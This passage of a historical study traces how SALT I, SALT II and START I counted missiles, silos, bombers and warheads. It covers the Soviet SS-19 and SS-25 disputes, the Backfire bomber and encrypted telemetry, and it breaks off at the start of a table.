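Neither side had to dig a new silo to increase its firepower. The United States had 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missiles, and was putting the new Minuteman III, with three MIRVs, into 550 of them. The other 450 kept missiles with one warhead:

$$550\times3+450\times1=2{,}100$$

The agreement still counted the Minuteman force as 1,000 launchers after its number of warheads increased. American officials had planned the increase before they signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), a set of American talking points, presents the doubling from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 as a reason to accept the freeze.

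The increase at sea was bigger. Each American missile submarine had 16 tubes, and the Navy was replacing the Polaris missile, which could attack only one target, with Poseidon. Lowenthal reports that a Poseidon missile carried nine or ten warheads on average, so one submarine could attack about 150 targets instead of 16. The Navy converted 31 submarines during the 1970s, putting about 4,700 warheads into 496 tubes.

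The Soviet Union started later but had more room to grow. Rowny, in *Edward L. Rowny*, the recollections of an American general who opposed SALT II, gives four warheads for the new Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. (These are American names for Soviet missiles.) The SS-17 and SS-19 replaced the single-warhead SS-11, and the SS-18 replaced the much larger SS-9. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), counted 1,410 Soviet silo-based missiles, each with one warhead. If 308 of those silos held SS-18s and the other 1,102 held SS-19s, the force would have had

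$$308\times10+1{,}102\times6=9{,}692$$

warheads, almost seven times as many as before. That is an upper bound, and the Soviet Union came nowhere near it while the agreement was in force. Firmage and Henry thought it could reach 6,700 or more by 1985 under the terms then proposed for SALT II.

Estimates published by the US Defense Department in those years, which include the weapons on bombers, come to roughly the following:

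| Strategic warheads and bombs | 1972 | About 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 8,500 |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 4,000 |

The United States therefore added about 2,800 weapons during the freeze, more than the Soviet force had when the freeze began. Both countries were building to the limit, and the Americans did so first and on a larger scale.

### What counted as a heavy missile

The Americans worried about the size of Soviet missiles as well as their number. A bigger missile can carry more warheads, and the SS-9 was far bigger than anything in the Minuteman silos. Kissinger told President Ford in 1975 that the agreement froze the launchers for such heavy missiles at 308. (The Heritage study gives 313.)

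The freeze would have meant little if the Soviet Union could convert its light-missile silos into heavy-missile silos, so Article II banned such conversions. But both sides wanted to replace old missiles with newer ones, and Article IV allowed that. The two articles were compatible only if the parties agreed on the boundary between light and heavy missiles.

The negotiators first tried to settle this by limiting the dimensions of missile silos. Minutes of a National Security Council (1975) meeting record Kissinger's account of the Moscow talks, which he had led as Nixon's national security adviser. Brezhnev agreed one day that silo dimensions would not increase at all, but the next day Leonid Smirnov, who ran the Soviet defence industry, withdrew the offer. The two sides then agreed that dimensions would not be "significantly increased", and defined this as an increase of no more than 10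 to 15 per cent.

They did not agree whether the limit applied to depth, to diameter or to both together. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its depth but with the square of its diameter:

| What grows | Extra volume at 10 per cent | Extra volume at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% |
| Both | 33% | 52% |

The Heritage study quotes Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, who maintained that the record of the talks allowed growth in only one dimension. The agreement itself contains no such limit. SALT II later replaced the rule with a cap on volume, which allows a silo's internal volume to grow by 32 per cent and leaves each side to choose the dimensions (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Widening a silo by 15 per cent without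 changing its depth produces the same increase.

The Americans also wanted to define a heavy missile directly, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of the signing, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated for the record that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the SS-11, the largest light ICBM then in service.

American officials never settled on a single meaning for "significantly" either. According to the Heritage study, the United States had told the Soviet Union that any missile above 70 cubic metres was heavy, a limit just above the SS-11's 69. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary in 1972, told a senator that growth of up to about 30 per cent was acceptable, which would put the limit at about 90 cubic metres. Kissinger told Ford that the United States had never explained the word.

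### The SS-17 and SS-19

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace some of its SS-11s with SS-19s. The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 per cent more than the SS-11, so it was heavy by either of the American figures. Yet American intelligence found no silo enlarged beyond the agreed limit.

This was possible because the rule limited the silo, while the size of the missile also depends on how much of the silo it fills:

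$$\text{missile volume}=\text{silo volume}\times\text{share filled}$$

If an SS-11 silo had a volume of 200 cubic metres (an invented figure), the SS-11 would have filled 35 per cent of it. A 100-cubic-metre missile would have filled 50 per cent, with no change to the silo.

Silos have spare room partly because most missiles use a *hot launch*, in which the engines ignite inside the silo and the exhaust needs a gap between missile and wall to escape. In a *cold launch*, pressurised gas pushes the missile out and the engines ignite above the ground, so the gap can be much narrower. The Heritage study quotes the defence analyst Colin Gray, who estimated that cold launch could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to 50 per cent. A missile 50 per cent wider and equally long has 2.25 times the volume.

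The SS-17 and the heavy SS-18 used cold launch. This method also leaves the silo reusable, although Lowenthal reports that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could reload one.

The SS-19 ignited its engines inside the silo instead of using cold launch, so its designers must have found the extra room elsewhere. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Ford that the silo was the same, and his colleague Carl Duckett added that in some cases Soviet engineers had dug it 15 per cent deeper while making it narrower. If the missile also became 15 per cent longer, it had to be only 12 per cent wider to reach 100 cubic metres, which a tighter fit in the silo could allow.

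### Violation or bad drafting

Kissinger told the meeting that the Soviet Union's actions were legal. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, thought they violated the American unilateral statement but not the agreement. He said this proved only how ineffective such statements are: "They make you feel good, but not much else."

Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, had an obvious interest in calling the SS-19 lawful. But Schlesinger, who had no such interest, also accepted that it was lawful, and the critics mostly did too. Gray wrote that the SS-19 violated only "a unilateral American understanding", and the Heritage study found that the new missiles violated the spirit of the agreement as Americans defined it, but not its letter.

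The best legal case for a violation is that Article II's ban on conversion to heavy missiles must mean something, and that a missile 45 per cent bigger than the one it replaces breaks any reasonable version of it. But the ordinary meaning of "heavy" doesn't settle the matter. Reference works usually put the launch weight of the SS-11 at about 50 tonnes, the SS-19 at about 105 and the SS-9 at about 180, so the SS-19 was somewhat closer to the missile it replaced than to the one everybody agreed was heavy. The American definition doesn't settle it either, because one party's statement cannot bind another that has openly rejected it. In 1978 the State Department reported that the Soviet delegation had made clear throughout that it did not agree with that definition.

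Some critics suspected the Soviets of bad faith. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critic's paper in the CIA's declassified files, refers to published analyses of Soviet "negotiating deception" in May 1972. The minutes give this a little support. Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had indignantly denied enlarging the silos and had ruled out every way of enlarging them except digging deeper, the method his engineers then used. But the Soviet refusal on the main question, the size of the missile, was public, and the Americans answered it in writing on the day they signed.

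So it was a negotiating failure, and the Americans knew about the gap when they accepted it. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of the talks in Congress, had predicted what the Soviet Union would do. The Heritage study attributes the gap more to Soviet interests than to American carelessness, since Soviet officials had reason to keep the definition vague while larger missiles were under development. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that Washington would have had to make concessions to get a definition or go without an agreement.

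The Americans also benefited from the vague wording. Kissinger pointed out that American silos had more unused space than Soviet ones, and that the MX, a large missile then in development, would be in the same class as the SS-19. Schlesinger noted the irony that putting the MX in American silos would violate the American statement, which only the United States had accepted.

The harm done by the gap is harder to judge. Critics argued that bigger missiles with more warheads would let the Soviet Union destroy the Minuteman force in a first strike. Soviet archives have since weakened that argument. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), found that American intelligence had substantially overestimated both the accuracy of the new missiles and the strength of their silos, and that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike. Nobody in Washington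 could have known this in 1975, because satellite images did not show how accurate the missiles were.

Defenders of the agreement could point out that, without the freeze, the Soviet Union could have installed the new missiles and kept adding launchers too. But the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* recounts that in 1972 officials in the Nixon administration had gone further, presenting the agreements as evidence of a deeper understanding that restraint was good for both countries. The SS-19 and the American warhead programme are both strong evidence against that claim.

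### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1936, a British official who suspected that a foreign cruiser exceeded the treaty weight limit could accuse its government or say nothing. The SALT agreements created a third option, the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972. An American and a Soviet commissioner met in Geneva with their deputies and advisers. By September 1979 the commission had held fifteen sessions and begun another.

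The commission considered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", and it worked out procedures for dismantling weapons. Lowenthal stresses that it was a place to negotiate, not a court, so raising a complaint did not guarantee a result. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise, so the public had to trust a process it could not observe. Graybeal, a former American commissioner, thought privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared it a violation.

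The clearest case the commission settled concerned old launchers. The Soviet Union had to start dismantling one old launcher for each new submarine tube above 740 when the replacement submarine began sea trials. By 1976 it was due to dismantle 51 and had fallen behind on 41. American intelligence had noticed, but the Soviet side admitted the delay in the commission before the United States could complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises, apart from minor discrepancies in procedure.

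The excess was small, at most 41 launchers in a force of about 2,358. The case was also easy to settle because both sides could count the silos and had signed detailed dismantling procedures in 1974. The Heritage study nevertheless took the discrepancies as a sign that the Soviet Union would exploit any relaxation in American surveillance.

A dispute about new silos took longer to settle. In 1973 American satellites found the Soviet Union building about 150 silos of an unfamiliar design in its missile fields. They had the doors and shock-absorbing suspension of missile silos, and would have violated Article I if they were launchers. Soviet officials said they were underground control posts for launching missiles. Colby estimated that crews could remove the equipment and install missiles in about six months. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that anyone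 would spend so much to disguise cheating, since the sites had tunnels, underground buildings and elaborate electronics.

The United States closed the matter in early 1977 because the silos were then in use as control posts. That was reasonable, but Jackson wanted proof that the silos would never become launchers, which Colby had told Ford nobody could provide.

Both sides complained. The Soviet Union objected to shelters the Americans had put over Minuteman silos, and Graybeal called this the one legitimate Soviet concern.

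The American side also raised the SS-19, but the commission had no agreed definition of a heavy missile. According to the State Department, the Americans raised it mainly to show how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles would matter in the next treaty. In 1975 Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Ford that he was seeking a definition based on throw-weight, and Kissinger replied that the Soviet Union would never accept one. Three years later the draft of SALT II separated light missiles from heavy ones by launch weight and throw-weight.

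## SALT II and its disputes over missile types and bombers, 1974–1986

SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States and let both sides put more warheads on each missile. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that the next treaty would set equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined and 1,320 MIRVed systems. According to the American narrative printed with the text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the talks then stalled over two new weapons, American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber the Americans called Backfire. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed deeper cuts, which the Soviet Union rejected. Christman credits the agreement to a compromise that May. The main limits went into a treaty lasting until the end of 1985, and the most disputed questions went into a protocol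 expiring in 1981. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

### Four ceilings

SALT II set four ceilings, each a sublimit of the one before. A silo for a MIRVed missile counted towards all four, a submarine tube for a MIRVed missile towards the first three, and a bomber with long-range cruise missiles towards the first two. The totals below come from the figures each side declared on the day of signing, which the American Presidency Project reproduces with the treaty.

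| Ceiling | What counted towards it | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Land-based launchers of MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |

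The Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 launchers or bombers within months of the treaty taking effect, and another 150 during 1981. The United States would have had to remove only 33. The treaty counted mothballed weapons, so the Americans could have done this by scrapping old bombers in storage.

The ceiling of 820 mattered most to the Americans, who feared the big Soviet land-based missiles. Without it, Soviet silo-based missiles could have carried up to 9,692 warheads, as calculated earlier for SALT I. With it, the Soviet Union could have had 308 SS-18s, 512 SS-19s and 590 missiles with one warhead each:

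$$308\times10+512\times6+590=6{,}742$$

That is about 30 per cent fewer, but still almost five times the 1,410 warheads the same silos held before the new missiles arrived.

### Counting by type

Because satellites cannot see the warheads on a missile in its silo, SALT II counted missiles by type. Once a type had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if its owner had also tested the type with a single warhead. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 both ways, so all missiles of these types counted as MIRVed. If one launcher of a type had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type also counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles.

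SALT II capped the warheads each missile type could carry at the largest number that type had released in tests, but it did not count total warheads. The cap for the SS-18 was ten. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and promised to keep to three. Counting warheads by the tested maximum would have given the 550 Minuteman IIIs a total of 3,850 instead of 1,650.

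Three further rules protected these caps. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which turns to a new aim and releases one warhead at a time. A state could practise fourteen releases in a test while dropping only ten warheads, and so learn how to deploy fourteen. The treaty therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, whether or not a warhead was released. It also banned lighter warheads on existing types of MIRVed missile, because they would leave room for more. If an existing type of missile carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a state could not test a missile with one small warhead and keep the spare capacity for others.

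### Derazhnya, Pervomaysk and Malmstrom

The launcher rule caused a dispute over two missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Of their roughly 180 silos, about 120 held SS-19s and 60 held older SS-11s, which could not attack separate targets. The silos looked so alike that American analysts could not be confident which missile each one held. The United States wanted to count all 180 as MIRVed. The Soviet Union objected because about 60 missiles without MIRVs would then count toward the ceiling of 820.

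Soviet negotiators replied by citing Malmstrom, an air base in Montana with 150 single-warhead Minuteman II missiles and 50 Minuteman IIIs. They argued that if silos that looked alike had to be counted the same way, all 200 should count as MIRVed. That would have raised the number of American MIRVed silos from 550 to 700. With 496 submarine tubes, the United States would have had 1,196 MIRVed launchers, four below the ceiling of 1,200, and would have had to retire other MIRVed launchers to deploy each new 24-tube Trident submarine.

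The Soviet argument was consistent, but the treaty did not adopt it. One clause counts every launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas towards the MIRV limits, no clause mentions Malmstrom, and the agreed American figure is 550. It was reasonable to treat the two differently, because Soviet analysts could follow the Minuteman programme through the budgets that Congress published, and the Americans had no such source for Ukraine. But the rule does not include this reason and depends only on the type of launcher. The two sides also agreed that any new or rebuilt launcher for MIRVed missiles must look different from other launchers on the outside.

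### Bombers and observable differences

Unlike SALT I, SALT II counted heavy bombers. Each bomber counted as one unit, as a silo did, whatever it carried. The treaty named the existing types, the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet side. A future aircraft would count if it could do a heavy bomber's job as well as these types, or if it was equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

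Some aircraft of a counted type were not used as bombers. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchevs as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in the air. Counting them as bombers would have been unfair, but ignoring them would have let the Soviet Union turn them back into bombers. The treaty therefore relied on *functionally related observable differences*, which are features that satellites can see and that show an aircraft cannot work as a bomber. An aircraft with no bomb bay doors, for example, cannot drop bombs from inside its body. The Soviet Union had six months to give its tankers such features. It could also leave the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine version of the Tupolev-95, out of the count without changing it.

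Existing bomber types faced an easier test for distinguishing aircraft with long-range air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) from those without. A B-52 without ALCMs only had to look different from one with them, and the difference did not need to affect what the aircraft could do. The United States needed this exception because, under a strict count by type, one B-52 with ALCMs would have made every B-52 count as a cruise-missile carrier. Adding the whole American bomber force to the 1,046 MIRVed launchers would have brought the total to about 1,600, above the ceiling of 1,320.

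The US Air Force therefore put a curved fairing on each B-52G that it converted, where the front of the wing meets the body. The fairing marked the aircraft as converted but played no part in carrying missiles. It was weaker evidence than a missing bomb bay, because a dishonest air force could have fitted missiles to a bomber and left the fairing off, though the racks under the wings and the work at the conversion plant might have revealed the cheating.

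The treaty also limited how many cruise missiles the bombers could carry. No bomber of an existing type could have more than 20, and the average over all cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28. The higher figure left room for a larger future aircraft. For example, the United States could have had 60 B-52s with 20 missiles each and 40 new aircraft with 40 each, which is 2,800 missiles on 100 aircraft, or an average of 28.

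These rules still favoured cruise missiles over MIRVs. A side with the full 1,200 MIRVed launchers could also have 120 cruise-missile bombers, which could carry up to 2,400 missiles if they were all B-52s. Beyond 120, it had to give up one MIRVed launcher for each bomber, so it could exchange a Minuteman III with three warheads for a B-52 with twenty cruise missiles. Bombs and shorter-range missiles did not count towards any limit. This was partly a category shift that both governments had agreed to. It was probably less dangerous than it sounds, because bombers take hours to arrive and have to get past air defences, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack on silos.

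### The Backfire bomber

American intelligence first saw a prototype of the Tupolev-22M, or Backfire, on the ground in July 1970. The twin-engined bomber had movable wings and weighed about two-thirds as much as a B-1. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, written by Croker, an American air force colonel, for a State Department seminar in 1979–80, follows the argument over the bomber through the negotiations. Early estimates put its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles. The first model fell short of its designed range because large wheel housings slowed it down. The second model had longer wings and no such housings. Published figures put its combat radius, the distance it could fly out and back without refuelling, at more than 2,500 nautical miles at high altitude.

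Whether that made Backfire a threat to the United States depended on its base and on whether the crew had to return. Seattle is about 2,150 nautical miles from the Soviet base at Anadyr, on the Bering Sea, so a radius of 2,500 would have allowed a return trip if the aircraft could stay high all the way, where it burns least fuel. New York is about 3,500 nautical miles from Murmansk, too far for a return trip. But a crew could have flown on to Cuba, about 4,600 nautical miles in total, and the studies Croker cites found that a one-way flight across the United States to a third country was possible.

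Flying low to avoid radar, carrying a heavier load or detouring around defences would have used up that margin. American agencies agreed that Backfire had at least a marginal intercontinental range, but the CIA's estimate was substantially lower than that of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials in the Pentagon's office for SALT called it either the best medium bomber in the world or the worst heavy one. The agencies also agreed that intercontinental attack was not its main role. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires about equally between its long-range air force and its naval aviation, and assigned them mostly to targets in Europe and at sea.

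Refuelling in the air would have removed most of the doubt about Backfire's range, and the aircraft had a probe for it from the start. But the American negotiators were reluctant to raise the subject, because their own bombers depended heavily on tankers and Washington wanted its tanker fleet kept out of the talks. If the Soviet Union had to count Backfire, it would also have insisted on counting American aircraft based in Europe, which could reach the Soviet Union but which SALT did not count.

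The two governments tried several ways of counting only some of the Backfires. In January 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 already built if all later ones counted. When the Soviet Union refused, he offered to limit American sea-launched cruise missiles in return for a separate limit of 275 Backfires until 1982, but got no agreement. Brezhnev had personally assured Ford that the aircraft was not a strategic weapon, and American officials came to think that he could not give way without losing face. The Carter administration stopped trying to count Backfires and instead asked the Soviet Union to promise to keep them out of Arctic bases, keep tankers away from them and hold production at the current rate.

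At Vienna, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give Backfire an intercontinental capability, "including by in-flight refueling", and would not raise the production rate. The statement omitted the rate, so Carter asked the Soviet side to confirm that it was 30 a year. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, refused to answer, and the dispute continued until Brezhnev confirmed the figure the next day. The Soviet side would not confirm Carter's view that any significant improvement in range or payload would break the promise. It replied, as it had over heavy missiles in SALT I, that American interpretations did not bind it.

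The statement pleased few senators. Critics pointed out that Brezhnev had promised not to give Backfire an ability it already had. A draft report of the Senate Armed Services Committee called the assurance false. The Foreign Relations Committee thought the United States could probably detect a large effort to improve the aircraft or build it faster, but it still wanted the Soviet Union to explicitly accept that the statement was binding. Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, asked whether a 31st or 32nd aircraft in a year would be enough reason to abandon it.

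At 30 a year, the Soviet Union would have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired, and the Armed Services Committee's draft projected a total of 375 to 400. Four hundred would have taken up 18 per cent of a ceiling of 2,250 if counted. The Foreign Relations Committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a bomber and each American FB-111, a smaller aircraft with a similar role, as half. Such fractions might have described the aircraft better than zero or one, but Moscow would have refused them.

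The argument for leaving Backfire out was probably the stronger one. Nearly every agency agreed that its range was marginal and that its main targets were elsewhere, and counting it would have reopened the question of American aircraft in Europe. The written promise was weak because it concerned intentions and left the aircraft unchanged. The treaty did set one firmer limit, under which Backfire would have counted in full as a heavy bomber if the Soviet Union had equipped it for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, worried that Soviet officials might claim that such missiles were not nuclear, which the Americans could not have checked. Carter therefore dropped his opposition to counting cruise missiles with conventional warheads too, including American ones.

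### The limit on new missile types

SALT II was also meant to slow the replacement of old missiles with better ones. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. The treaty set the upper weight limit for light missiles at the weight of the SS-19, the missile that had caused the argument over SALT I.

A limit on new types needs a definition of "new", since every government improves its missiles. SALT II treated an ICBM as new if it differed from the types already flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in its type of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Any one of these differences was enough. Because the comparison date was fixed, a state could not avoid the definition by enlarging a missile in successive steps of 5 per cent.

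The negotiators expected a new missile's design to change during development, so they fixed its dimensions at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Measurements from the last twelve of those launches could not differ from one another by more than 10 per cent. Lighter versions of an existing missile were allowed if they weighed less because they carried fewer warheads and, in some cases, less fuel.

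The treaty also banned the Soviet SS-16. Its lower stages were very similar to those of the SS-20, which the treaty did not count, and American analysts could not easily have told the two apart once they were deployed. The ban extended to the SS-16's third stage, warhead vehicle and aiming device, the parts needed to turn an SS-20 into an intercontinental missile.

### An SS-13 with a new name

The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980 Carter asked it to delay because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the treaty as long as the other did, and President Reagan, who had opposed it as a candidate, made a similar commitment in 1982. The planned reductions depended on the treaty taking effect, so the Soviet Union did not have to cut its total to 2,400 or 2,250. The United States instead held it to the 2,504 it had declared in 1979.

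In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it the one new type SALT II allowed. A few months later it began testing the SS-25, a truck-launched missile with a single warhead. American officials said the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore banned. Soviet officials replied that it was a modernised SS-13, a missile they had first tested in the 1960s.

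The SS-13 was the only earlier missile that the Soviets could have claimed the SS-25 was a version of. The SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages. Most Soviet ICBMs burned liquid fuel, so the SS-25 would have counted as new compared with any of them, even if it was close in size. The SS-16 also had three solid-fuel stages, but the treaty had banned it.

The two missiles were about as long and as wide as each other, so the dispute was mainly about throw-weight. Reference works usually give the SS-25 a throw-weight of about 1,000 kilograms. Whether that was within the limit depended on the figure for a missile that was by then about fifteen years old:

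| Throw-weight of the SS-13 (kg) | Most that a modernised version could have (kg) | Increase, if the SS-25 had 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 630 | 67% |
| 800 | 840 | 25% |
| 950 | 998 | 5.3% |
| 960 | 1,008 | 4.2% |

The Soviet claim was true only if the SS-13 had a throw-weight of at least 952 kilograms, and the Soviet side reportedly said that the Americans had underestimated its throw-weight. SALT II listed the largest number of warheads tested on each MIRVed type and the number of launchers in each category, but it gave no throw-weight for any missile, so its figures could not settle the matter. The negotiators had agreed on a 5 per cent tolerance but not on the numbers it applied to.

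The definition of throw-weight also left some room for argument. It included the warhead, the devices for aiming and releasing it, and the decoys that accompany it. On an old missile with one warhead, engineers could disagree about whether a piece of equipment was an aiming device or part of the last stage. This could change the figure somewhat, but it would have had to increase an SS-13 throw-weight of 600 kilograms by more than half.

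Later figures support the American side and suggest that the Soviet Union had probably deployed a second new type, the SS-25, and called it an old one. The Soviet government declared throw-weights for its missiles under the 1991 START I treaty, and reference works based on those declarations give 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START defined throw-weight in its own way, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in definition does not easily explain so large a gap. The same works give the SS-25 a launch weight of about 45 tonnes, against 51 for the SS-13. That difference of 12 per cent would by itself have made the SS-25 a new type.

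The United States also had reason to dislike the rule. The MX was its one permitted new type, and from 1983 the Reagan administration was planning a second, a small single-warhead missile nicknamed Midgetman.

### Encrypted test data

Analysts estimate throw-weight from telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends to the ground by radio during a test flight. For a stage in flight,

$$m=\frac{F}{a}$$

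where *F* is the engine's thrust, *a* is the acceleration that instruments on board measure, and *m* is the mass that the engine is pushing. Suppose, with invented figures, that just before the last stage burns out its thrust is 100,000 newtons and the acceleration is 50 metres per second squared. The stage and its payload then weigh 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,000, the throw-weight is the other 1,000.

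In this calculation, an analyst who overestimates the thrust by 5 per cent gets a mass of 2,100 kilograms and a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms, which is 10 per cent too high. If the throw-weight estimates for an old missile and a new one are each wrong by 10 per cent in opposite directions, two identical missiles can seem to differ by about 20 per cent. A tolerance of 5 per cent was therefore hard to check even with good telemetry.

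The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt part of its telemetry. SALT II allowed each side to withhold telemetry from the other by encrypting it, except "whenever such denial impedes verification" of the treaty. The negotiators did not list which measurements verification required or say who would decide. When the Americans complained, Soviet officials asked which data they were missing. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have shown how much they could learn from the signals and how they did it.

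American officials had good reason to keep this secret, but doing so weakened their complaint, because the Soviet Union could say it was withholding only what the treaty allowed. Yet the treaty limited throw-weight, launch weight and the number of warhead releases, and its negotiators knew that telemetry helped to establish all three. If the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all the telemetry from the SS-25's flights, as the Americans claimed, it would be hard to argue that this did not impede verification.

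Encryption had less effect on the baseline, because the SS-13's figure depended on signals from flights of the 1960s and early 1970s, which the Soviet Union could no longer encrypt. But encryption made the SS-25's figure less certain, and it made another rule nearly impossible to check, which forbade a single warhead weighing less than half the missile's throw-weight. American officials argued that the SS-25 broke this rule even if it was an old type. They based this on a single test for which they had usable data.

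### Findings, replies and the end of restraint

Reagan sent Congress three reports on Soviet compliance in 1984 and 1985. The first, in January 1984, called the encryption a violation and the SS-25 a probable violation. The second, a year later, called the SS-25 a violation as well. The administration also thought the Soviet Union had probably deployed the banned SS-16 at the Plesetsk test range, and by the end of 1985 it had concluded that the Soviet force exceeded 2,504 launchers and bombers. Because the treaty had never taken effect, Reagan accused Moscow of breaking a political commitment, a weaker charge than breaking a treaty in force.

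The Soviet government denied the charges and made its own. It complained that the United States had not ratified a treaty it had signed, and that the American cruise missiles deployed in Europe from 1983 circumvented the limits. The second complaint was weak, because only the protocol had banned deploying such missiles, and the protocol would have expired at the end of 1981. But it had the same basis as American complaints about Backfire, since both concerned weapons that could reach the complaining side's territory and that SALT II left out.

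American supporters of arms control doubted some of the findings. Because the evidence was secret, the public versions gave few of the numbers behind their conclusions, and outsiders could not check the throw-weights. The administration had also wanted to abandon the treaty before making any findings. These were fair reasons for caution, and the SS-16 finding remained uncertain. But later figures for the SS-25 suggest that the administration was right on the most important technical charge.

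Until 1986 Washington mostly kept to the limits. In 1985 the United States had 550 MIRVed missiles on land, 31 older submarines with 16 tubes each and six Trident submarines with 24:

$$550+31\times16+6\times24=1{,}190$$

A seventh Trident submarine would have brought the total to 1,214, above the ceiling of 1,200, so Reagan decided to retire an older submarine to stay within the limit. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, because the Soviet Union had not kept its commitment. He added that he did not expect the American force to grow much in number, and that it would not have more launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet force.

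An eighth Trident submarine was by then ready for sea, and the Navy retired two more of its older submarines, which brought the missile total back to 1,190. That left room for 130 bombers with cruise missiles under the combined ceiling of 1,320. In November 1986 the Air Force put the 131st into service, which raised the combined total to 1,321. The Soviet government condemned the decision but said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

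## Counting warheads from START I to the end of New START, 1982–2026

SALT II limited missile launchers and bombers but not the total number of warheads they carried. In June 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), in which the Reagan administration wanted to limit warheads. Satellite images still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators agreed on a number of warheads to count for each type of missile and bomber. Each side could then count the other's launchers and bombers and multiply by these numbers.

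George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the resulting treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. The treaty text (State Department, *START Treaty*) gave each side seven years to reduce its forces to at most 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers with at most 6,000 warheads. Missiles could account for at most 4,900 of these warheads, with sublimits of 1,540 for heavy missiles such as the Soviet SS-18 and 1,100 for mobile land-based missiles.

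### Attributed warheads

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a "warhead" in START I was "not a physical object, but a unit of account". Under this method, called *attribution*, the parties assumed that every deployed launcher held a missile, and that every missile of a type carried the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. For most types, this was the largest number that the owner had released in tests, as in SALT II, which also counted by type.

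Like SALT II, START I had to stop a state from testing a missile with one small warhead and keeping the capacity to carry more. It set a minimum count for most new types, calculated by dividing 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. In the American commentary's example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram warhead gives 4.4, so it counts as at least four warheads. Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to warheads, but the Soviet side insisted on 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient.

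Attribution sometimes counted warheads that were no longer there. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia, but a table by the Arms Control Association still lists 526 in Ukraine under START rules, because the missiles and bombers that had carried them had not yet been scrapped. According to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), the empty silos of retired American Peacekeeper missiles still counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 submarine tubes that the Navy had converted so that they could no longer hold ballistic missiles. These errors did little harm, since the owner could correct the count by destroying the launcher, which was the purpose of the treaty.

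### A force that meets the limit

Bombers produced much larger errors in the other direction. START I counted a bomber without long-range air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with ALCMs counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These reduced figures applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers with ALCMs, and any beyond that counted at full load.

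The notional force below meets every limit in the treaty.

| | Number | Warheads counted for each | Total counted | Warheads each could carry | Total it could carry |
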